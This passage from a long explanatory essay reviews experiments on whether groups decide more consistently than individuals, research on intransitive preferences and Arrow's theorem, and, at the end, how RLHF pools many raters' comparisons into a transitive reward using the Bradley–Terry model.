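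Other economists have kept a constant discount factor for the group and weakened the unanimity condition instead. Hayashi and colleagues describe several versions. Feng and Ke (2018) treat each person's later selves as separate people whose agreement is also needed, and conclude that the group must be more patient than any of its members. Billot and Qu (2021) require the group to respect unanimity only on trade-offs between two periods. The group can then use the average discount factor of 0.7 and never reverse a plan, but it will still choose the 140 next period when both members would rather divide the payment.

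## What experiments find when groups and individuals face the same choices

The planners who balanced other people's payments in the laboratory each decided alone. In other experiments, people discuss a choice and make it together, and researchers compare the groups' choices with those of individuals. Groups usually do better than individuals when one member can show the others which answer is right. Otherwise, they are often no more consistent than individuals, and sometimes less.

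### Choices with and without a demonstrably right answer

Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, gave people both kinds of choice. In one task, people chose between two lotteries, and the roll of a 20-sided die determined the prize:

- Lottery A pays €35 with a 20 per cent chance, €30 with a 5 per cent chance and €5 with a 15 per cent chance.
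- Lottery B pays €35 with a 25 per cent chance, €10 with a 10 per cent chance and €5 with a 5 per cent chance.

Someone who looks only at the prizes may prefer A, because its middle prize is €30 and B's is only €10. But B is better for anyone who wants more money:

| Chance of winning at least | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| €35 | 20% | 25% |
| €30 | 25% | 25% |
| €10 | 25% | 35% |
| €5 | 40% | 40% |

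B stochastically dominates A, meaning it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given sum or more, and a better chance for some sums. One can turn A into B by raising the €30 prize to €35 and raising the prize on two of the die's faces from €5 to €10. Most people who hear this argument will agree that choosing A is a mistake.

The other tasks were versions of Allais's problem and tested the independence rule of expected utility theory. In a common-ratio task, people chose between €18 for certain and a lottery that paid €24.50 or nothing. Another question offered the same prizes but divided every chance of winning by four, so the certain €18 became a one-in-four chance of €18. Expected utility theory requires people to choose the safer option both times or the riskier one both times. Many people instead choose the safer option in the first question and the riskier one in the second,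 like the person who preferred a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million.

A common-consequence task changes an outcome that both options share. In one example, people chose between €8 for certain and a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of €25, a 60 per cent chance of €8 and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. Both options include a 60 per cent chance of €8. Replacing that with a 60 per cent chance of nothing leaves a 40 per cent chance of €8 against a 20 per cent chance of €25. The same change is made to both options, so it should not affect the choice.

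Psychologists call a task intellective if it has a demonstrably correct answer, and judgmental if it is a matter of taste or opinion. Baillon and colleagues treat the dominance task as intellective and the Allais tasks as judgmental. A person who takes the certain €18 can say that they value certainty, and no calculation can prove them wrong. The money-pump argument for independence implies that their two choices are inconsistent, but few people would think of it in a short conversation. It also doesn't show which choice they should change.

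### Groups that find the better lottery

In *Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2007) tested dominance with a card game. A computer showed two sets of face-down cards whose colours depended on a hidden state that was equally likely to be Up or Down.

| Hidden state | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 black, 2 white | 6 black |
| Down | 2 black, 4 white | 6 white |

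Players turned over a card on the left, and the computer put it back and shuffled. They then learned which colour would pay 30 cents and drew again from either side. If black pays, players should switch to the right after a black first card and stay on the left after a white one. After a black card, the chance of Up is two thirds, so the chance of drawing black is 6/9 on the right and (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9 on the left. After a white card, the chances are 3/9 on the right and 4/9 on the left.

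The researchers also offered a much simpler choice between a 5/9 and a 6/9 chance of winning $2. The table shows how often people chose the worse option.

| | Individuals | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 29.4% | 24.3% | 9.2% |
| Simple choice | 8.7% | 3.0% | 0% |

The difference between individuals and pairs in the card game could be due to chance, but groups of three did clearly better than either. Since errors were rare in the simple choice, the researchers conclude that people who chose the worse option in the card game did so by mistake, not because they preferred it.

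Psychologists often explain results like these by saying that "truth wins". Suppose a share x of people can work out the odds, and one such person is enough to convince a group. People who can't work out the odds, and groups made up only of such people, err with probability α. Overall, individuals err with probability α(1 − x) and pairs with probability α(1 − x)². Setting these equal to 0.294 and 0.243 gives x = 17 per cent and α = 36 per cent. The model predicts that groups of three will err α(1 − x)³, or 20 per cent, of the time, but they actually erred less than half as often.

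A majority vote without discussion would not explain the result either. If three people each err independently 29.4 per cent of the time, their majority errs about 21 per cent of the time. Discussion therefore probably helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone. But different people played alone and in groups, so the researchers could not compare a group's choices with its members' earlier individual choices.

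### How a vote can make consistent people inconsistent

Groups have no such advantage in the Allais tasks. Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, gave pairs common-ratio tasks and found that their agreed choices were inconsistent in much the same pattern as individuals' choices. They also looked for signs that working in a pair made people's individual choices more consistent, and found none, with one exception.

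A majority vote can make a group less consistent than its members. In an example from Baillon and colleagues, 30 per cent of people choose the safe lottery in both questions and 30 per cent choose the risky lottery in both, so 60 per cent are consistent. The other 40 per cent choose the safe lottery first and the risky one second. If we draw groups of three at random and let the majority decide each question, most of the groups are inconsistent:

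| Members | Probability | Group's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Three inconsistent people | 0.4³ = 6.4% | Safe, then risky |
| Two inconsistent people and one consistent | 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 28.8% | Safe, then risky |
| One inconsistent, one always safe and one always risky | 6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 21.6% | Safe, then risky |
| Two or three who are always safe | 21.6% | Safe both times |
| Two or three who are always risky | 21.6% | Risky both times |

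The first three rows add up to 56.8 per cent. In the third row, two of the three members are consistent, but they vote against each other on both questions, so the inconsistent member decides both. Larger groups are inconsistent more often, because 70 per cent of people choose the safe lottery in the first question and 70 per cent choose the risky one in the second. With 25 members, the majority is inconsistent more than 96 per cent of the time.

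Voting can also reduce inconsistency. Suppose 40 per cent of people always choose the safe lottery, 30 per cent choose safe then risky, and 30 per cent choose risky then safe. Then 60 per cent of people are inconsistent, but only 43.2 per cent of groups of three are. The two kinds of inconsistency partly cancel, as the wine tasters' random mistakes did.

### Separating the vote from the discussion

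Baillon and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effects of aggregation (voting) from those of communication (discussion). They put 156 students at Erasmus University Rotterdam into 52 sessions of three. In stages 1 and 3, everyone chose between lotteries alone. In stage 2, 21 groups discussed the choices and decided by majority, 18 groups discussed them and had to agree unanimously, and the students in the 13 control sessions chose alone. The lotteries had similar structures but different prizes in each stage. At the end, the researchers paid out one choice, and if it was a group's choice, all three members received the same amount.

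To find out what voting alone would do, the researchers counted the stage 1 choices of each group of three students as votes. The table shows these simulated majorities beside the actual results.

| | Stage 1, alone | Simulated majority, stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chose the dominant lottery** | | | | |
| Control | 42.6% | 33.8% | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Majority groups | 42.9% | 41.9% | 63.8% | 62.2% |
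| Unanimous groups | 31.5% | 22.2% | 48.9% | 50.4% |
| **Chose safe, then risky (common ratio)** | | | | |
| Control | 38.5% | 49.2% | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| Majority groups | 38.9% | 50.5% | 56.2% | 43.0% |
| Unanimous groups | 45.0% | 63.3% | 58.9% | 49.6% |

Majority groups chose the dominant lottery 63.8 per cent of the time, up from 42.9 per cent when the same people chose alone. The rise was about 21 percentage points, compared with six in the control sessions, where students had only practice to help them. The researchers attribute the groups' improvement to both voting and discussion, but the simulated majorities suggest that discussion accounted for most of it. A vote on the stage 1 choices would have produced the dominant lottery only 41.9 per cent of the time, because most students had started with the wrong answer.

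In nearly 40 per cent of the groups, somebody made an argument based on dominance, though without using the term. Groups without such an argument improved no more than the control sessions. Members of the groups that heard the argument also chose better when they were alone again in stage 3, so they had learned something rather than just deferring to a colleague. But the researchers could not choose which groups would hear the argument, and under majority rule the students in those groups had already chosen the dominant lottery more often in stage 1. The statistical analysis adjusts for this difference, but such students may also have learned faster.

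In the common-ratio problems, by contrast, the inconsistent pattern rose from 38.9 to 56.2 per cent in majority groups and stayed the same in the control sessions. Voting alone accounts for most of the increase, since the simulated majorities showed the pattern 50.5 per cent of the time. The remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. The students' stage 1 choices were close to those in the 56.8 per cent example: 27.4 per cent were safe both times, 22.9 per cent were risky both times and 38.9 per cent were safe, then risky. The control students never voted, but majorities formed from their choices would also have been less consistent than the students were individually. When the members of majority groups chose alone again, the pattern fell to 43.0 per cent.

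In the common-consequence tasks, about half of the students' pairs of choices were inconsistent in stage 1, mostly in the opposite direction to the Allais paradox. Students took the risky lottery when the alternative was certain and the safer one when neither option was certain. This pattern became less common in stage 2, but it also did in the control sessions. Groups that had to agree unanimously chose the risky lottery both times in 63.0 per cent of cases, up from 31.5 per cent for their members alone. The figure fell back to 30.2 per cent in stage 3.

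The difference between voting and discussion may explain why Bone and colleagues found no increase in inconsistency. In a pair, no majority can outvote a dissenter. If one member of each pair gets their way on both questions, and that member is of average consistency, pairs will be just as inconsistent as individuals.

### Putting a value on health

People often make medical decisions together with a spouse or a doctor, but health economists usually ask individuals how they value different states of health. In one method, the standard gamble, a person compares 50 years in some state of poor health with a gamble that offers either 50 years of full health or death within a week, and says what chance of full health would make the two equally good. In the other, the time trade-off, the person says how many years of full health would be as good as 50 years in that state of poor health.

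Each answer gives a value between 0 and 1. A person who would accept a 58 per cent chance of full health values the state at 0.58, and one who would accept 25 years of full health values it at 0.50. If people follow expected utility theory and value every year equally, the two methods should give the same value. In practice, the standard gamble usually gives a higher value.

Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of individual and collective decision making*, tested whether discussion would close this gap. They first had 163 business students, working alone, value three health states. Some then repeated the task in pairs, talking until they agreed, and everyone finally repeated it alone. Others worked alone throughout, so the researchers could measure the effect of practice. For these students, the average value of the worst state was 0.58 with the standard gamble and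 0.50 with the time trade-off, the same as in the example.

Working in pairs did not reduce the gap or make people more likely to give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Pairs were better than their members had been at giving worse states lower values, but those members had started out worse at this than the control students, and the pairs only caught up. Values rose with practice whether people worked alone or together.

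The students probably had similar views about health, so they had little to teach each other. A doctor and a patient might influence each other more. Attema and colleagues also cite an experiment with money in which groups were more patient and more consistent over time than individuals, unlike the planners who had to balance other people's discount factors. Members of a real group can persuade each other to be more patient, whereas the planners had to treat the discount factors as fixed.

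### When discussion spreads mistakes

Discussion can also make people less accurate. Isopi, Nosenzo and Starmer (2014), in *Does consultation improve decision-making?*, showed 342 students two paintings and paid them £1.50 each time they correctly guessed whether Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky was the artist. A student who knows the right answer cannot easily prove it to others. Before answering privately, 270 of the students discussed the paintings for five minutes in online groups of six.

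| Correct answers | Without discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 51% |
| One | 33% | 13% |
| Two | 38% | 36% |

Students who had talked to others earned 22 per cent less than those who had not. In 38 of the 45 groups, at least four of the six members gave identical answers to both questions, although nobody had asked them to agree. Students in unanimous groups rated the discussion 6.6 out of 10 for helpfulness, compared with 2.4 in groups where no answer had a majority. The lower earnings came mainly from students who gave their group's majority answer.

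These groups were very consistent, in that their members agreed with each other, but they were often wrong. Discussion had removed the independence that the jury theorem requires.

Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, studied another kind of consistency, whether different juries treat the same case alike. They recruited 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, for 509 mock juries, most with six members. Each jury considered one of fifteen injury cases. The jurors first recorded their own views, then tried to agree on how severely to punish the defendant, on a scale from 0 to 8, and how much the defendant should pay in punitive damages. The table shows five of the cases.

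| Case | Average rating, jurors alone | Average rating, juries | Median award, jurors alone | Median award, juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaman injured by molten sulphur | 5.52 | 5.83 | $1,500,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Child swallows allergy medicine | 5.15 | 5.28 | $1,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Airbag opens unexpectedly | 3.77 | 4.07 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Radiation from a computer monitor | 2.56 | 1.93 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
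| Fall on an escalator | 1.36 | 1.13 | $0 | $0 |

Jurors who thought a case serious became harsher after discussion, and those who thought it minor became more lenient. About one jury in five awarded at least as much as its harshest member had proposed beforehand. Psychologists call this shift towards extremes group polarisation. One explanation is that members hear more arguments for the side most of them already favour; another is that they want to appear at least as committed as everyone else.

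Juries' awards were much less predictable than the median of their members' original figures, with a standard deviation of $14.1 million compared with $2.7 million. Michael Saks had argued that juries should reduce variation because they combine several people's views. That would be true if a jury pooled its members' figures by taking their average or median. The difference between the median and the jury's actual award is an effect of communication among jurors, and here it outweighed the benefit of pooling.

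Schkade and colleagues concluded that the extra variation was mainly due to polarisation pushing awards up, rather than to randomness. An award cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so awards spread out as they rise, and the study found the same relationship between the average award and its spread for juries as for individuals. Defendants still face a wider range of possible awards for the same conduct.

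Juries agreed much more about punishment ratings than about money. Between sets of juries that had judged the same fifteen cases, the correlation was 0.69 for ratings and 0.24 for dollar awards. The researchers therefore suggested that juries could rate a defendant's conduct and leave someone else to convert the rating into dollars. Exxon, which like any large company had an interest in limiting punitive damages, supported the research.

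### What reviewers mean by "rational"

Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, conclude that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, reach the same conclusion from 25 years of research. But in most of the games they review, being rational means calculating well and caring only about one's own payoff, which is different from having coherent preferences.

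In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $5. Whatever the other player does, each earns more by not cooperating. Kugler and colleagues report that groups cooperate less often than individuals in nearly all of the main series of experiments on this game. Possible explanations are that members support each other in being selfish, that they expect other groups to be greedy, and that being in a group makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

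Groups are more rational by this standard, but a person who always cooperates because they care about the other player's earnings can satisfy transitivity, menu independence and expected utility theory. Groups' selfishness may not make them richer, since two groups that both refuse to cooperate get $1 each instead of the $3 each they would get by cooperating.

Kugler and colleagues describe mixed results outside games. Groups are less overconfident than individuals, and less likely to think after an event that they had known it would happen. But they are more likely to put more money into a failing project. In one experiment, Slaughter, Bagger and Li asked individuals and groups to choose between imaginary job applicants, with an inferior applicant added as a decoy. The decoy had a stronger effect on the groups, so they violated menu independence more than individuals did.

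Ant colonies resisted decoys, perhaps because most scouts visit only one site, whereas members of a human group usually look at all the options. A decoy may also give group members an easy argument, since one applicant is clearly better than the decoy and the other is not. Kugler and colleagues report a similar weakness in investment clubs, which are more likely than individuals to favour companies with an obvious good reason to buy, although such reasons do not improve their returns. Groups therefore seem to be drawn to choices that are easy to justify, which helps when the justification is sound, as in the dominance task.

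### A broader test of consistency

The Allais tasks compare only two choices at a time, but economists can also test whether a long series of choices is consistent. In *Collective Rationality*, Cai (2025) registered a plan to do this with 320 people in groups of three and five. Participants divide points between a blue account and a red one in 25 rounds, and the exchange rate between the two changes each round. They do this first alone and then in groups.

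The experiment uses an index developed by the economist Sydney Afriat to measure consistency. People contradict themselves if they choose one division when they could have afforded a second, and then choose the second when the first would have cost less. The index measures how much their budgets would have to shrink to remove every such contradiction. A score of 1 means there are no contradictions, while a score of 0.9 means the budgets would have to shrink by 10 per cent.

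Each member also makes a private choice at the start of every group round, so the researchers could compare the average of the members' choices with the group's choice. This would separate the effect of aggregation from the effect of communication, as the simulated majorities did. Cai scheduled the experiment for November and December 2025, and the registry entry contains no results.

### Rating the coherence of organisations

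Laboratory groups meet for an hour or so, while companies and governments last for years. In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein asked other scientists to rate the coherence of such organisations, to test the common assumption that a more intelligent AI system will pursue its goals more coherently. Four volunteers compiled a list of 60 organisms, people, organisations and AI models. Five people ranked the list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis.

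In a survey by Sohl-Dickstein, organisations that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and the same was true of living creatures and AI models. But the people ranking coherence often disagreed widely, while those ranking intelligence mostly agreed. Sohl-Dickstein described the survey as a pilot and suggested that the raters may have understood coherence differently.

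The wording probably contributed to this. It covered how well something's behaviour can be explained as the pursuit of a single fixed goal, how well it matches a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids undermining itself. Critics object that these are different properties. A thermostat pursues one simple goal, so it does well on the first. A large charity that runs schools, hospitals and farms does worse on it, even if its departments work together perfectly. A company whose sales team promises products that its engineers have cancelled is incoherent because it undermines itself, even if everyone in it wants only to make a profit.

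Raters may also have confused complexity with incoherence. As Sohl-Dickstein points out, people find it harder to understand the plans of more intelligent beings, so a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand fewer of its actions. A big company's decisions may look erratic to outsiders for the same reason.

Sohl-Dickstein speculates that an organisation's internal rules may let many people pursue a goal more coherently than any of them could alone. The survey cannot test this, because the raters did not compare organisations with their own members. The raters also had trouble comparing organisations with people, and at least one ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual because organisations are made of people. A better test would give a company's board and each of its directors the same set of connected choices and count the contradictions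 in each one's answers.

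## How one person's inconsistency can come from competing criteria

When a company's directors vote, the majority's preferences can form a cycle even if every director has transitive preferences. A single director can produce the same cycle by comparing each pair of options on several criteria and choosing the one that wins on more of them.

### Counting criteria as votes

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, predicted cycles in people who base their preferences on many criteria. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, describe how May tested this by asking 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners:

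| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. The partners' rankings on the three criteria follow the same pattern as Rosa, Tom and Priya's rankings of the swimming pool options, so a student who gives each criterion one vote prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is Condorcet's cycle.

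Seventeen of the 62 students had this cycle, and none had its reverse. The other 45 had transitive preferences, and 21 of them ranked the partners from most to least intelligent.

May took the shared direction as evidence that the 17 were counting criteria, but slips would also make that direction more common. A student who ranks by intelligence, looks or wealth alone needs only one slip to produce this cycle (on A and C, if ranking by intelligence) and two to produce the reverse. Still, slips alone do not explain the result. If every student ranked by one criterion and was equally likely to slip on any pair, this cycle would be most common when they misjudged a third of the pairs. Even then, only about nine of the 62 would have it, and about five would have the reverse.

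As with votes, requiring more than a bare majority of criteria may still not prevent cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that with twelve options, choosing whichever of two options wins on at least eleven of twelve criteria can produce a cycle.

Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, built the same trap into choices about health. They asked 98 economics students to choose between options such as these, two at a time:

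| | Chance of immediate death | Further years of life for survivors | Days a week with migraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 15 | 1 |
| B | 33% | 20 | 0 |
| C | 13% | 30 | 2 |

B beats A on two criteria, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two, so counting criteria predicts a cycle. One student had this cycle and five had the reverse. With a second set of options, two students had the predicted cycle and six had the reverse. Schmidt and Stolpe had adjusted the options after a trial run so that slips would produce both cycles about equally often, and chance could explain differences this small.

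Hardly any of these students seem to have counted criteria, possibly because they had numbers to work with. They could ask whether five more years of life were worth a one-in-three chance of death, but May's students could not tell how much richer "rich" was than "well off".

### Ignoring small differences

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied a different shortcut. An employer who cares most about intelligence might pick the candidate with the higher IQ, but pick the more experienced one if the gap is less than three points. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 116, 118 and 120, and those with lower IQs have more experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first.

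Tversky looked for this pattern in choices between five gambles, a to e. From each gamble to the next, the prize fell by 25 cents, from $5.00 to $4.00 overall, and the chance of winning rose by 1/24, from 7/24 to 11/24 overall. Tversky showed each chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. He tested 18 Harvard students, selected the eight who seemed most likely to show the pattern, and had them choose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks.

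One student chose gamble a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose e over a 85 per cent of the time. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time. He found cycles in six of the eight students and judged five of them statistically significant. Another student explained that he went by the prize when two gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

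The pattern was less common when the gambles were spaced differently. Among 36 other students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, six when the chances of winning were further apart, and eight when the prizes were closer together.

Tversky thought shoppers do the same thing. A car buyer who starts with a basic model at $2,089 adds power steering for $78, a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, because each looks cheap beside the price of the car. After several more additions the car costs $2,593, and the buyer would now rather have the basic model.

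A chooser who gives each option its own score always has transitive preferences, because numbers are transitive. Tversky also considered people who compare two options on one criterion at a time and add up the differences. He proved that with three or more criteria, their preferences are sure to be transitive only if the weight of each difference is proportional to its size, so a $10,000 gap in salary must count twice as much as a $5,000 gap. Counting the criteria on which each option is better breaks this condition because a narrow lead counts as much as a wide one, and the employer's rule breaks it because it ignores small gaps.

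How options are presented may affect which method people use to choose between them. Tversky suggested that voters are more likely to score politicians separately if each one presents a whole programme in turn, and to compare them point by point if the politicians debate one issue after another. Sleboda and Sokolowska (2017), in *Measurements of Rationality*, found that people who evaluated each option as a whole had highly transitive preferences. People who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers also had highly transitive preferences, so careful thinking may partly explain both results.

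### Moving between several rankings

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that a person can fail Tversky's test without ever having a cycle. They imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two places. She always picks the nearer one, but she teaches in a different building each day:

- On Mondays, she ranks the places alumni centre, library, coffee shop.
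- On Wednesdays, she ranks them library, coffee shop, alumni centre.
- On Fridays, she ranks them coffee shop, alumni centre, library.

Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Tversky's test would show a cycle, although her preferences are transitive every day, because the test combines her three days by majority, as if they were three voters.

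Regenwetter and colleagues call this a mixture of rankings and propose a different test for it. A transitive ranking can include at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. So if a person has some transitive ranking at every moment, the percentages for the three preferences cannot add up to more than 200. The table applies this test to four people choosing among A, B and C.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Total |
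|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking (A, B, C), with slips 20% of the time | 80% | 80% | 20% | 180% |
| Three rankings in turn, like the adviser | 67% | 67% | 67% | 200% |
| A cycle, with slips 20% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% | 240% |
| A cycle, with slips a third of the time | 67% | 67% | 67% | 200% |

The first two people pass the test and the third fails. The fourth has a real cycle but makes mistakes so often that the percentages are the same as the adviser's. Passing the test therefore shows that a mixture of rankings could explain someone's choices, but not that it does.

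A person can also fail this test while passing Tversky's. Someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time, appears to rank A first, B second and C third. But the percentages for A over B, B over C and C over A (90, 90 and 30) add up to 210, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

Most of Tversky's evidence fails this test. The student described above chose a over c 70 per cent of the time, c over e 60 per cent and e over a 85 per cent, for a total of 215. But with only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily push the total that far over the limit (p = 0.34). Six of the eight students exceeded the limit at least once, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount.

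Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 sets of older data and found significant violations in four, no more than false alarms would produce. But each set pooled many people's choices, so a minority with real cycles could have gone unnoticed. In a new experiment, 18 students who had not been selected for inconsistency chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in each of three sets. One student violated the limit significantly, in two of the three sets.

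A mixture could also explain May's result. Suppose each student picked one criterion at random for each question. The student would then agree with the majority of the criteria two thirds of the time, so the chance of May's cycle would be (2/3)³, or 30 per cent, and of the reverse cycle (1/3)³, or 4 per cent. Among 62 students, that would be about 18 cases of May's cycle and two of the reverse. May found 17 of the first and none of the second. Since so many students ranked by intelligence, they probably did not all choose criteria this way, but May's data are not enough to tell students who counted criteria from students who switched between them.

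Other researchers still think that some cycles are real. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* cites experiments by Butler and Pogrebna, who concluded that their participants' cycles reflected intransitive preferences and not noise. They used gambles in which each option tends to beat the next. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give an example of such numbers, here turned into dollars:

- Gamble A always pays $3.
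- Gamble B pays $2 with a 60 per cent chance and $5 otherwise.
- Gamble C pays $1 with a 40 per cent chance and $4 otherwise.

Gamble A pays more than B 60 per cent of the time, B pays more than C 64 per cent of the time, and C pays more than A 60 per cent of the time. Someone who always takes the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore have the same cycle of preferences every time.

### How often individuals violate transitivity

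The rate of intransitive answers depends heavily on what people are comparing. Tyumeneva and Vergeles (2021), in *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, asked 250 students which of two motives for studying mattered more to them, such as interest in the subject or getting a diploma. About 5 per cent of the sets of three answers were intransitive. They compare this with an earlier study in which people ranked themselves and others by height, weight and personality. The table lists these figures alongside those from other experiments, including Starmer and Sugden's (1998) experiment on gambles.

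| What people compared | Sets of three answers that violated transitivity |
|---|---|
| Height and weight | 4% |
| Motives for studying | 5% |
| Health and length of life | 6–8% |
| Gambles (Starmer and Sugden) | 14% |
| Personality | 12–25% |
| Marriage partners | 27% |
| College applicants | 31% |

Guessing would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time if people cannot declare a tie. The last figure, from Tversky's second experiment, is a poor estimate for people in general, because he selected 15 of 36 students and designed the applicants' profiles to produce cycles. A rate of 4 or 5 per cent is weak evidence of cyclic preferences, because people make mistakes even about height.

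Consistency also varied widely between people. About 60 per cent of the students who compared motives had no violations in 27 sets of answers, while the least consistent student had violations in 44 per cent of sets. Letting another group of students call two motives equally important hardly changed the average violation rate, which suggests that near-ties were not the main cause of violations.

These rates count inconsistent answers, whatever their cause. For one student and one set of gambles, Regenwetter and colleagues checked 200 combinations of three answers and found 49 cycles, about as many as guessing would produce. Yet the percentages fitted a mixture of transitive rankings perfectly. If the student was moving between rankings, he or she had a transitive ranking at each moment but still gave answers that were inconsistent with each other, which is all a dealer would need to run a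 money pump.

### Arrow's theorem inside one mind

If a person's criteria are like voters, Arrow's theorem may apply to a single person. Okasha makes this argument about scientists in *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Kuhn versus Arrow*. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had said that there is no unique method for choosing between theories, because scientists can reasonably weigh criteria such as accuracy and simplicity differently. Okasha replies that choosing between theories has the same form as a vote, so there may be no acceptable method at all.

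Arrow's conditions also apply when criteria replace group members. With three or more options, any method that meets all the conditions except non-dictatorship must let one criterion always prevail. May's students who ranked the partners by intelligence avoided a cycle by letting that criterion prevail.

The usual reply is that one person can compare how strongly different criteria favour each option. A job seeker can decide that an extra $5,000 a year makes up for 20 more minutes of travel a day, and then give each job a score. This avoids inconsistency in the same way as adding up utilities, but it is easier for one person. The job seeker trades pay against travel time, so their choices can reveal how much weight they give each. The councillors' choices could not reveal how much weight Rosa's utilities should have against Tom's, because neither of them trades one for the other.

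Morreau (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Kuhn Vindicated*, gives a second reply. Voters can change their minds about the candidates, so a voting rule has to handle every combination of rankings. But simplicity can rank two given theories in only one way. A scientist choosing between the astronomy of Ptolemy and that of Copernicus needs a method that works for the rankings those theories have, and Arrow's theorem does not rule out such a method.

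The first reply assumes that people have stable rates of exchange between criteria, but they often don't. Which of two gambles seems better can depend on how the experimenter asks. Many people choose gamble P over gamble Q but put a higher price on Q when asked to price each. Schmidt and Stolpe show that this amounts to a cycle. If someone values P at $8 and Q at $10, they prefer Q to $9 and $9 to P, yet they choose P over Q.

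### How this changes the comparison with groups

One person who cares equally about intelligence, looks and wealth can have the same cycle of preferences as a committee of three who each care about only one of them. Both can remove the cycle by scoring each option separately, but the person only has to settle their own priorities, while the committee's members have to agree on whose priorities count for more. Tversky cites evidence that people who see their own cycles tend to correct them. Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that a person's cycle may only roughly approximate a transitive preference that more thought would uncover, whereas societies "can hardly be said to have preferences at all".

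Real groups face both problems at once, because each member has several criteria. In *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, List extends Arrow's theorem to this case and finds that a group risks domination by a single criterion as well as by a single member. The problem remains even if members agree on how to line up the options under each criterion, although such agreement would prevent cycles if there were only one criterion.

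Mixtures of rankings also affect how researchers should measure individuals. Pooling repeated answers removes random slips, but pooling the adviser's answers creates a cycle that she never had on any one day. An experiment that compares a group's single vote with each member's most frequent choice over many weeks would therefore be comparing a vote among people with a vote among one person's changing rankings.

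## What happens when many raters are combined into one reward for an AI system

Companies that build chatbots pool comparisons from many people who disagree, then turn those comparisons into scores. Ranking by score is always transitive, so the result never contains a cycle, unlike the adviser's pooled choices.

### From comparisons to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe its three steps:

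1. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The developer repeats this with many prompts and raters.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score that predicts the raters' choices.
3. The developer adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

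The second step nearly always uses the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give each response a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, a gap of 0.69 gives the higher-scoring one a two-thirds chance, and a gap of 1.1 gives it 75 per cent. Because each response has a single score, the reward is transitive however the raters answer, even at random. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but it relies on the same formula.

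The formula requires more than transitivity. Suppose 75 per cent of raters prefer A to B and 75 per cent prefer B to C. The odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so the formula requires odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, for A over C. If only 80 per cent prefer A to C, the majority's preferences are transitive but no scores fit all three figures. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a measure, based on the logarithms of these odds around each triangle of responses, that is zero exactly when some set of scores fits.

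### A cycle that turns into a tie

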